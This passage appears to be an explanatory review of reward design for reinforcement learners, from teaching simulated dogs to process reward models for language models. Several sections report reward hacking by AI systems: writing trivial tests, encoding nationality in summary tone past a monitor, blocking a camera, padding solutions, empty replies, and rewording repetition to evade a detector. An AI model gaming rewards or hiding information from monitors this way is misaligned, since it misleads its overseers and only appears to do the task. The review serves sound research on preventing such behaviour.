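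Few people would think of teaching a dog to go home in this way, and such problems are hard for computers too. Zhang and colleagues prove that computing the smallest expected number of steps for a particular lesson is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of states grows. They leave open what happens when the teacher can give only rewards within a fixed range, as everyone who taught Chuang's dogs had to do.

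Their comparison with other forms of teaching suggests that reward is a poor way to convey a policy. Without a teacher, a good Q-learner needs on the order of H³SA/δ² steps to come within δ of the best return. An optimal teacher who uses rewards can reduce this to about HSA if every state is reasonably easy to reach. A teacher who can demonstrate the right action in any state she chooses needs only S demonstrations, because the learner doesn't have to try anything out.

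### Training the teachers

People who fall far short of a computed ideal might teach better if they are shown it. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tried this with 20 people who taught a robot arm to reach a point. Each person saw eight situations, which showed the arm's position and an arrow for its next movement, and rated every movement with a slider. The robot then calculated a policy from the eight ratings, without any exploration, taking future rewards into account.

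The ideal reward for this skill is easy to state:

reward = −0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²)

When the arm is 30 millimeters from the target and moves 20 millimeters, the ideal reward is −13, whether the arm moves toward the target or away from it. The robot can predict where a movement leads, so the teacher only has to rate how bad its position is and how much effort it is using. A teacher who judges moves as right or wrong would naturally reward movements toward the target. In one training example, a large movement takes the arm straight to the target but should get the lowest possible rating, −100, because the ideal reward penalizes large movements.

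Half of the participants practiced with a second bar on the screen that showed the ideal reward. After practice, with that bar removed, their ratings were 83 percent closer to the ideal than before, and the robot they taught strayed 89 percent less from the best path. The ten people who practiced without the bar did not improve detectably.

Sun and colleagues also had everyone teach the arm to reach a line, a skill for which nobody received guidance. The guided group's ratings came 64 percent closer to the ideal. The robot's errors fell by 70 percent, but with so few people this could be chance (p = 0.27). The experiment therefore shows better ratings on the new skill, but doesn't establish that the robot learned it better. Some of the p-values for the ratings are far too small for groups of ten, which suggests that the test treated each rating as coming from a different person.

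The improvement may not last either. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), people demonstrated movements to a robot, guided by a score computed from the theory of optimal teaching. Once the guidance stopped, they kept little of their improvement. Sun and colleagues tested people only at the end of the same session, so their experiment doesn't show how someone would reward a robot a week later.

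A computed ideal is also reliable only if its model of the learner is accurate. Chuang's dog was a program that behaved exactly as the calculation assumed, but people don't. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, participants looked at sample necklaces and tried to work out the three patterns used to make them. Examples chosen by a model of good teaching helped them more than examples drawn at random from the valid ones, but those chosen by other people helped most.

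## Learners designed for the feedback people give

A designer who can't count on well-trained teachers can change the learner instead. In the garden task, for example, people taught the route home more often to action-signaling dogs than to dogs that collected rewards. Several other designs also treat a reward as a comment on the learner's action, though their designers disagree about what the comment means.

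### Counting "right" and "wrong"

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that the teacher labels moves "right" or "wrong" and that each label is accurate with probability C. Their algorithm, Advise, keeps a tally for every action in every state: the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the tally is Δ, the probability that the action is correct is

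C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

Suppose C is 0.7, and Fido's owner has called his step from the second tile to the third right four times and wrong once. The tally is 3, so the probability is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 = 0.93

A single "right" gives 0.7, and a tally of 0 gives 0.5. The action-signaling learners in the garden used nearly the same rule, and gave a biscuit the same weight as one label from a teacher with a C of 0.88.

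Each move has a separate tally, so Fido gains nothing by circling. Each round of the four-move loop adds a "wrong" to the tally for the step into the flowerbeds. After three rounds, the probability that this step is correct has fallen to 0.07, and the "right" labels for the other three moves can't raise it.

A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS objected that counting labels turns them into values. Each tally is a value, but a learner can gain from a loop only if it adds up values across moves, and Advise doesn't.

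Griffith and colleagues designed Advise for learners that also get a reward from the task itself. The learner runs a version of Q-learning on that reward and estimates how likely each action is to be best. It then multiplies these probabilities by those from the labels and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the learner's experience gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, while the labels give left 0.3 and right 0.93. The products are 0.18 and 0.37, so the learner goes right about two thirds of the time. If the task's own reward contains a loop, as the points in the boat race did, the labels can discourage the learner from following it but can't remove it from the reward.

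Griffith and colleagues used simulated teachers to compare Advise with three other ways of using feedback in two small video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. They varied how often and how accurately the teacher responded. Advise collected the most reward in six of the eight tests. One of the other methods, which added the feedback to the game's reward, could get stuck in endless loops when feedback was rare or inconsistent. In Pac-Man, the character went back and forth between two neighboring squares until the ghost came close.

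### Labels from 26 people

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers from a university campus. The volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man, which paused after each move so they could press a key to label it correct or bad. A program with C set to 0.7 then used each person's labels while it learned the game over the course of 1,000 plays. A simulated teacher that knew one winning policy also judged the same moves.

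The table gives the program's average score over the 1,000 games.

| Source of the labels | One board | Another board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as criticism | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher because they accepted any sensible way to win, whereas the simulated teacher marked a move as bad whenever it differed from its own policy.

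The volunteers gave no label about 30 percent of the time. The program learned faster when it counted silence as "right", even if the teachers had been told the opposite. However, labeling every recorded move "right" also worked better than labeling every move "wrong", because the recorded games were better than random play. So the faster learning doesn't show that people mean approval when they say nothing.

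Q-learning eventually masters these boards without a teacher, so the labels only sped up its learning. The volunteers also never saw the program respond to their labels. The garden experiments are better evidence that people can teach a whole policy to a learner of this kind, because the learner in them had only the feedback to learn from.

Advise requires the designer to guess C, and when Griffith and colleagues set it to 0.55 for a teacher whose true accuracy was 0.8, most of the benefit disappeared. The formula also treats each mistake as independent, but a teacher who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again, which increases the learner's confidence in the error. And a label on one state gives no information about any other. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz use a neural network to extend labels to similar states, but they tested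 it only in simulation.

### Praise for doing better than before

Counting labels also assumes that "right" means the same thing throughout a lesson. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with teachers on Mechanical Turk. Each teacher watched a scripted dog walk to a goal three times. The dog was supposed to take the shortest route that avoided some green squares.

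On the first two walks, some dogs went straight through the green squares, some avoided them by a needlessly long route, and some took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the long route. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback for the first step of that walk, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Dog's first two walks | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Through the green squares | +9.8 |
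| Long route | −18.3 |
| Best route | −10.8 |

Teachers tended to reward a step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. If a teacher calls a mediocre step right four times early on and wrong four times later, Advise ends with a tally of 0 for that step and has learned nothing about it.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behavior:

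A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the return from behaving as usual from s onward. If Fido usually gets a return of 2 from some tile and a certain move would give him 2.5, the move has an advantage of 0.5. Once he always makes that move, his usual return is 2.5 and the advantage is 0. A teacher whose feedback follows the advantage therefore stops rewarding the move once Fido makes it every time.

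People follow this pattern only partly. Teachers punished a dog for taking the long route even when it had already done so twice, although it was doing no worse than before and the advantage of its step was therefore about 0. They may have been comparing its route with the best one. In the garden, teachers still gave about 0.43 for a correct step after seven perfect days, when the advantage was 0. Feedback does depend on the learner's behavior, but the advantage is at best a rough model of that feedback.

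### Changing the policy directly

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for this kind of feedback. It has no table of expected returns. Each piece of feedback, f, directly changes the numbers that determine the policy, written θ:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

In this rule, π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps the learner from favoring an action merely because it tries that action more often.

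Suppose Fido stands on the second tile with a preference of 0 for each of his three moves. The probability of a move is proportional to e raised to its preference, so each move has a probability of one third. He steps up and gets a biscuit worth 1. With a learning rate of 1, his preference for up rises by 0.67 and the other two fall by 0.33, which brings the probability of stepping up to 0.58. If that probability had been 0.95 before the biscuit, the same biscuit would have raised the preference by only 0.05.

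The rule doesn't include what Fido can earn from the next tile, so a biscuit for stepping forward doesn't make stepping back more attractive. But any reward strengthens the move that earned it, even if another move would be better. If a teacher rewards every step onto the path, Fido may settle on whichever direction he happened to try more often.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve, though a better policy may still exist. The teacher can only estimate the advantage, because she sees the learner's actions but not the probabilities with which it chooses them.

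The version for robots adds eligibility traces so that feedback also applies to earlier moves, which can bring the loop back. If a trace is multiplied by 0.9 at each move, later feedback counts toward a move with weights of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, as in a discounted return with γ = 0.9. The three biscuits after the flowerbeds would then outweigh the shock for entering them. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and its ordinary trace was multiplied by 0.95 each time, so only about a fifth of the credit remained after one second.

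One of the researchers trained this robot, a TurtleBot with a camera, using a game controller that sent feedback of +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviors, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the myopic learner that predicts the teacher's feedback, it learned only the three simplest. To teach one of the other two, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to a cylinder and gave +4 to reinforce the whole approach.

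TAMER also forgot behavior it had learned because of how it interpreted feedback. The trainer gave it many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, and later a single reward for the same behavior. TAMER treated the smaller total as a correction, lowered the reward it predicted for staying still, and drove off. Under COACH, that single reward would have strengthened the behavior. But the trainer knew both algorithms and used techniques that COACH was built to exploit, so we can't tell from the comparison how an ordinary owner would fare.

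*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw images in Minecraft. In *CueLearner* (2025), the teacher gives feedback by choosing from a few options that indicate how to improve an action. This is more informative than a number and easier than demonstrating the right action.

### Why an exact advantage can't make a loop profitable

COACH avoids loops by not adding up feedback. A learner that does add it up would also be safe if the teacher gave it the *optimal advantage*, which compares each action with the best one available instead of with the learner's usual behavior:

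A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The stars mean that the learner behaves optimally afterward. V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) in that state, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. Any loop that includes a wrong move therefore has a negative total reward, while Fido can always get 0 by following the target policy.

In the garden example, suppose the task gives +1 for entering the house and −1 for stepping onto each garden tile, with a discount factor of 0.9. The table compares feedback from the teacher who judges every move with two kinds of advantage. One advantage is measured against a dog that currently paces on the path and never enters the house, so his usual return from every tile in the loop is 0.

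| Move | Judging each move | Advantage over the pacing dog | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth tile into the garden | −1 | −1 | −1.19 |
| Garden to the second tile | +1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Second tile to the third | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third tile to the fourth | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for the loop | +2 | −1 | −1.36 |
| Fourth tile into the house | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The advantage over the pacing dog can be positive, since going in would be an improvement, but it still gives the dog being trained no reason to circle. Both advantages equal the task's reward plus potential-based shaping, with each tile's value as its score. He gains nothing by circling as long as the teacher keeps comparing him with the same behavior.

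*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea beyond human teachers to signals that depend on how competent the learner already is, which resemble an advantage more than a fixed reward. A designer who feeds such a signal to an ordinary reward maximizer is then relying on the signal to be accurate.

### Mistaking an estimated advantage for reward

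An estimated advantage is less safe. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines how such estimates go wrong when a program learns from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of behavior and chooses the better one, and the program fits a reward function to many such choices.

The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose every step earns a reward of −1, and the learner walks two steps toward the goal in one clip and two steps away from it in the other. Both clips total −2, yet nearly anyone would choose the first. Knox and colleagues found in earlier work that people's choices fit better with *regret*, which measures how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible, than with total reward. If people choose this way, the program learns the optimal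 advantage, which its designer mistakes for a reward.

The mistake is harmless if the estimate is perfect, and the best policy is then the same for any discount factor. But comparisons don't determine the level of these numbers. If both clips have three moves, adding 0.2 to every move's number raises both totals by 0.6, so the new numbers fit the person's choices just as well.

Suppose the estimates for the garden are all 0.2 too high. Entering the house from the fourth tile is now worth 0.2 instead of 0. Stepping back is worth −0.19 + 0.2 = 0.01, and the next step forward is worth 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, pacing forever is worth

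(0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.81) = 1.0

so Fido stays outside, although the numbers still rank the moves on every tile correctly.

If the estimates are too low, the learner has an incentive to finish as soon as it can, even in the wrong way. Suppose a gap in the fence by the start also ends the lesson, without any reward. Leaving through it has an optimal advantage of −0.73. If every estimate is 0.4 too low, leaving totals −1.13, while the four correct moves to the house total −1.38 after discounting, so Fido leaves through the gap.

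Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with 1,080 sets of learned estimates. They compared two learners. One, the reward maximizer, treated the estimates as rewards and maximized their sum, while the other took the action with the highest estimate in each state. The two performed equally well in 1,005 cases. In 73 of the other 75, the total reward around the most profitable loop predicted which learner would do better. The reward maximizer never stopped when that total was positive and always stopped when it was negative. Knox and colleagues had formed this hypothesis while studying the same 90 worlds, so it needs a test on new ones. They also generated the preferences from the regret model instead of asking people.

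Knox and colleagues consider several remedies. The simplest is to take the action with the highest estimate, since adding a constant to every action's estimate doesn't change which is highest. But as with any myopic learner, the estimates may be useless if something blocks the route. A designer could also subtract each state's highest estimate from all the estimates in that state, which makes the best action worth 0. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policy if people do compare total rewards.

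Another option is to let some clips continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step. Comparing these clips with others shows the program whether a normal move is worth more or less than 0. In simulations, this brought the estimates for the best actions closer to 0, but not all the way.

Chat models such as ChatGPT may have avoided the problem by accident. According to Knox and colleagues, the designers of these models learned rewards from comparisons but then trained each reply as if the conversation ended there, which sets γ to 0. That is hard to justify if the learned values are rewards, but correct if they are advantages.

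Better ways of collecting comparisons can improve training, but they leave open how to interpret the comparisons. In the user study of *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts could compare groups of behaviors instead of pairs. With the same amount of time for feedback, this produced better policies in seven of ten sessions, without any change to the learner.

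### Taking foresight from an overseer

Myopic learners avoid loops but need someone else to look ahead for them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make this division of labor explicit. In their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the learner chooses the action with the largest sum

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a program or another AI model.

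Suppose Fido is on the fourth tile and the overseer's approval for each move is the discounted value of the tile it leads to. Adding reward and approval, Fido gets 1 + 0 for entering the house, 0 + 0.81 for stepping back, and −1 + 0.81 for stepping into the garden, so he enters the house. The overseer gives 0.81 for a wrong move, but that can't draw a myopic dog into a loop. The sums equal the optimal advantages plus 1, so they rank the moves in the same order. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval is ideal in this sense, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects the value of continuing as the expert would.

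MONA is mainly meant to prevent a learner from cheating in several steps without the overseer noticing. Experiments on three tasks compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The feedback covered whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they were varied enough. The ordinary learner wrote trivial tests that bad code could pass. The MONA learner earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of tests.

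In another task, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. The ordinary learner encoded the nationality in the tone of its summaries, and a monitor did not detect this. The MONA learner scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

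The third task, Camera Dropbox, is most like Fido's garden. A program has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. An ordinary learner blocks the camera with one box so that it can push in both and earn two rewards. Like the pacing dog, it delays the end of the episode to earn more. The fully myopic learner pushed in one box and finished.

The approval in this grid world came from the value of the intended behavior, and Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to it to see how much accuracy mattered. With larger errors, a fully myopic learner often failed at the task. A learner that looked a few steps ahead performed well again without cheating, but one that looked further ahead blocked the camera.

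### What MONA gives up

A MONA learner won't discover a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have had great difficulty learning such a move, since no human overseer would have approved it. When they published the method in January 2025, they did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also accepts that myopic training reduces performance, and warns that a very capable system could still exploit the approval itself.

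MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could hard-code the answers needed to pass its tests. A designer has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, just as Fido's owner has to judge each move correctly.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action, or the reward loop returns through the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan example by basing the approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The learner again hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, because this led the copy to make the decision that earned approval. The learner was still myopic, but its immediate approval now reflected the future reward.

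This is awkward in practice because the easiest way to tell whether an action was useful is to see how it turned out. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to train overseer programs to supply the approval. He first checked the data released with the original experiment. In that data, an ordinary learner cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes, while a MONA learner with exact approval cheated in none and completed the task as intended in 99.9 percent. The best of Heath's overseers also prevented cheating, but the learner it supervised completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

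That learner trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. It may have failed because the approval was poor or because it had hardly begun to learn. A learner that can't yet push a box into a hole has also had little chance to cheat.

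## Language models that are rewarded for each step

An AI agent that fills in web forms can fail in the same way as the dog that paced outside the house. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, warns that an agent rewarded for each step on a website will keep filling in fields and never submit the form. Rewarding only submitted forms would remove this incentive, but an agent that never submitted one would get no reward to learn from.

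Developers face the same choice when they train a language model to solve problems in several steps. Most current methods reward only a correct final answer, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Save the Good Prefix*. A common method samples several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every solution is wrong, the model learns nothing, even though some steps may be correct. Of 3,000 wrong solutions that Liu and colleagues examined, 88 percent had at least one correct step before the first error.

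*Tev* (2026) reports an extreme case from a data-warehouse task. Two versions of a language model made 192 attempts in groups of eight, and every attempt earned 0 for the finished task. But scores on a measure of partial progress varied within every group. Some attempts reached full progress and apparently earned nothing because the model never gave the command to submit its work.

Rewards for single steps have a poor record in training, despite their appeal. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, listed learned step scores among their unsuccessful attempts. According to *SHAPE* (2026), researchers have increasingly turned to step rewards calculated by rule. Both papers describe published research, and companies may train their newest models differently.

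### What a process reward model scores

A *process reward model* is a program, usually itself a language model, that reads a problem and a partly written solution and scores the latest step. It learns from steps labeled "correct" or "incorrect". People can supply the labels, but this is expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most widely used set has 800,000 labels and covers only 12,000 problems.

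In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labeled the steps automatically. They had a language model finish the solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

Such a label records whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step helped. A sentence like "Let us continue" barely changes the chance of success, so it can count as correct. The state trainers in the garden judged the dog in a similar way, rewarding any step onto the path.

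### What ten useless steps can earn

Gao and colleagues trained language models on the sum of the step scores plus a reward for a correct answer. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, a solution earned

total = sum of the step scores + 5 if the final answer is correct

Suppose a model can solve a problem in five steps that score 0.9 each. It can also add ten useless steps that score 0.6 each.

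| Solution | Step scores | Reward for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, correct answer | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Fifteen steps, correct answer | 10.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Fifteen steps, wrong answer | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |

The padded solution gets more reward than the short one even when its answer is wrong. Ten extra steps make up for a wrong answer if they average more than 0.5 each, and every further step with a positive score adds to the total until the response reaches its maximum length.

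The models that Gao and colleagues trained padded their solutions. The number of steps rose sharply, and eventually some steps contained only a single word or an emoji. Asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, one model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (which scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Solve" (0.93). Even the later steps "ready" and "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13. The response earned 146.42 in total, and since no step can score more than 1, it must have had more than 140 steps.

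### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues tested two corrections. One of them, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the five useful steps in the example earn 0 each and the ten useless ones lose 0.1 each. The short solution then totals 5 and the padded one totals 4. A useless step that scores above the threshold, as "Solve" did, would also earn 0.

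Since no step can now earn a positive reward, a model that will probably get the answer wrong loses the least reward by writing little. Knox and Stone rejected all-negative feedback for their robots for a similar reason. The reward for a correct answer weakens this incentive to write little, but only on problems the model has some chance of solving.

*Delta* pays for each step the difference between its own score and the next step's score. The last step but one earns its full score, and the last step earns nothing beyond the reward for the answer. If five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, their rewards are

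+0.1, −0.1, +0.2, +0.7 and 0

which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. A fifteen-step solution with the same first step also gets 0.9, so padding gains nothing.

Gao and colleagues tested these rewards on a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a standard set of mathematics problems:

| Reward during training | Problems solved, percent |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
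| Correct answer and summed scores | 11.16 |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30 |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68 |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The summed scores harmed the model within the first of five passes through the training problems, which is where the figure of 11.16 comes from. Clip and Delta prevented this, but across six models, using both changed accuracy on these problems by only −0.42 to +0.86 points compared with rewarding the answer alone.

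### What is left after the scores cancel

Delta's rewards telescope, like those of potential-based shaping, but Delta subtracts the later score from the earlier one, whereas shaping does the reverse. The terms left after cancellation also differ. In shaping, the total reward from any point onward includes the score of the learner's current state, which its next action cannot change. Delta's total from any step before the last instead includes the score of the step the model is choosing.

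Delta can therefore change which step is best. Suppose one step scores 0.95 and leads to a correct answer 60 percent of the time, while another scores 0.5 and does so 65 percent of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 5, the first step is worth 0.95 + 3 = 3.95 and the second 0.5 + 3.25 = 3.75, so the model learns to take the step that is less likely to lead to a correct answer. Delta makes the model myopic about step scores but not about the final answer, a split similar to MONA's.

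Rewarding each step with the later score minus the earlier one doesn't automatically solve the problem either. In the garden, a loop earns nothing under shaping because the dog ends on the tile where he began. A text only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state. If the score of a partial solution were its number of steps, every new step would earn 1. The intermediate scores would still cancel in the sum, but fifteen steps would earn 15 and five would earn 5.

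For tasks that end, the shaping theorem also requires the final state to have a score of 0, as *TACO* (2026) states. In the example, meeting this condition would subtract 15 from the long solution's total reward and 5 from the short one's. *TACO* trains models to use tools and rewards the improvement in the model's answer after it uses one. Because the training method departs from the theorem's conditions, the paper uses the theorem only as an argument for this form of reward.

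*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) rewards the model for the change in score from one step to the next, and these rewards add up to the score of the finished response. Repeating a step therefore adds to the total reward only if it raises the final score. But a scorer that gives longer responses higher scores could still reward padding.

### Paying for the worst step

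Cheng and colleagues replace the sum of the step rewards with their minimum, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step. Adding a step can therefore never raise the score. In the example, the five-step solution scores 0.9 and the fifteen-step one scores 0.6.

In practice, they multiply each score r by a weight and then add up the results as before:

weight = e^(−r/T) / (sum of e^(−r/T) over all steps)

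They set T to 0.1, which gives nearly all the weight to low scores. The fifteen-step solution comes to 0.61, close to its true minimum of 0.6.

In one of their training examples, the response had three planning steps followed by six solution steps that contained errors. Training on the sum of the step rewards made the planning more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so the model could learn to keep planning without solving the problem. Training on the minimum step reward made every step less likely, especially the first wrong one.

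Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on human labels and used it to train three open models. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in five mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | Worst step only | Correct answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

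For the last column, Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers to only about 800 of some 8,000 training problems. With step scores, the models needed about 30 percent as much training to reach the accuracy that answer checks alone produced. When the researchers summed the step scores instead, training collapsed at step 25, even with the answer checks. By step 80 the average had fallen to around 30.

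The 53.3 average is less impressive than it looks. Of its 5-point lead over answer checks alone, 4.5 points come from one of the five tests, on which the model scored 82.5 instead of 60.0. The averages also come from the best version of the model saved during each run.

### Empty replies and endless repetition

When the scorer was the only source of reward, even the minimum eventually failed. At about step 270, the model began to give empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", and the scorer rated them highly. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scorer reads from left to right, so its rating of a harmless opening can't take into account that nothing follows. The minimum may make this worse, because a shorter reply has fewer steps that could be scored as bad.

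The model also learned to write its whole solution as one step when the training method compared its score with an average per step, because this comparison penalized solutions with more steps. Changing the comparison solved the problem.

Repetition was harder to prevent. In a run with doubled step rewards, long and repetitive responses began to pass the answer check at training step 361, and training collapsed four steps later. Cheng and colleagues tried counting such responses as wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words that their repetition detector missed.

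*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) again found that a model gave empty or nonsensical replies when its reward came from a scorer trained on human labels. With a scorer trained on machine-made labels for the same data, the model didn't give such replies, but it wrote its entire solution as one long step.

Averaging the scores doesn't prevent padding. Rahman and colleagues tested a reward that weighted the share of correct steps at 40 percent and the scorer's assessment of the whole solution at 60 percent. A five-step solution with one wrong step has a share of 0.8, but adding ten correct steps raises it to 0.93. During training, the model's solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39, with simple additions spread over several lines. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four ways of using the scorer that they compared.

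Another of their rewards divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the model put its whole solution into a single step. This reward and one based only on the verdict both gave about 41 percent accuracy on three tests. The best reward reached 44 percent. It reinforced only the correct steps in solutions that scored above the group's average and discouraged only the wrong steps in solutions that scored below it. With this reward, the model also padded its solutions with extra steps unless those steps carried a penalty.

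When the only reward was the verdict of a scorer that first explained its judgment of each step, the trained model solved 47.4 percent of problems in six tests, compared with 43.9 percent for a model trained on known answers. The training required strict format rules, because without them the model appended an unrelated problem that it could solve and was rewarded for solving that instead.

Some designers punish repetition directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that earn partial credit by repeating early steps, and uses a penalty of 0.3 for responses that keep repeating steps without reaching the answer. Like the shock for entering the garden, this penalty works only if it exceeds the reward for repetition.

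Liu and colleagues use the scorer only to find the first error. A wrong solution gets a single reward for all the steps before that error, however many there are, so adding useless steps doesn't increase it. This reward is never larger than the reward for a correct answer.

### How padding differs from pacing

In a positive reward cycle, the learner returns to an earlier state, as the pacing dog does when it returns to the same tile. A padded solution is not strictly such a cycle, because a language model's state includes everything it has written so far. Repeating a step therefore leads to a new state with a longer history, but it still earns reward because the scorer gives the second copy a score similar to the first. The web agent comes closer to a true cycle, since it can fill in a field, clear it and fill it in again.

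People supplied the feedback in the garden, but here a process reward model usually supplies it, even if that model learned from human labels. It may give rewards differently from a person training a dog. Process reward models also differ from one another. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public ones and found that two were most sensitive to extra steps and two others to the position of a step. The test used simple, fixed changes to existing solutions, so training a language model with these reward models might expose other weaknesses.

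A language model can gain reward from judgments that are wrong. It can also gain reward as the learner in the garden did, by adding up judgments that could each be sensible. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained models on step scores alone. The scores became nearly perfect while accuracy stayed the same, and the paper attributed 43 percent of the gain in reward to changes of style rather than better reasoning.

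Experiments by Cheng and colleagues help separate the two faults. They kept the same scorer and changed only how they combined its scores, which delayed the failure from step 25 to step 270. Summing the scores was therefore largely responsible for the early collapse. The later collapse happened because the scorer gave high marks to empty replies.

Even a perfect judge of correctness would leave the model an incentive to pad its solution, because a true but useless step is still correct. To remove this incentive while still summing the step rewards, the scorer would have to give useless steps zero reward, which would require it to determine what each step contributes to the solution.
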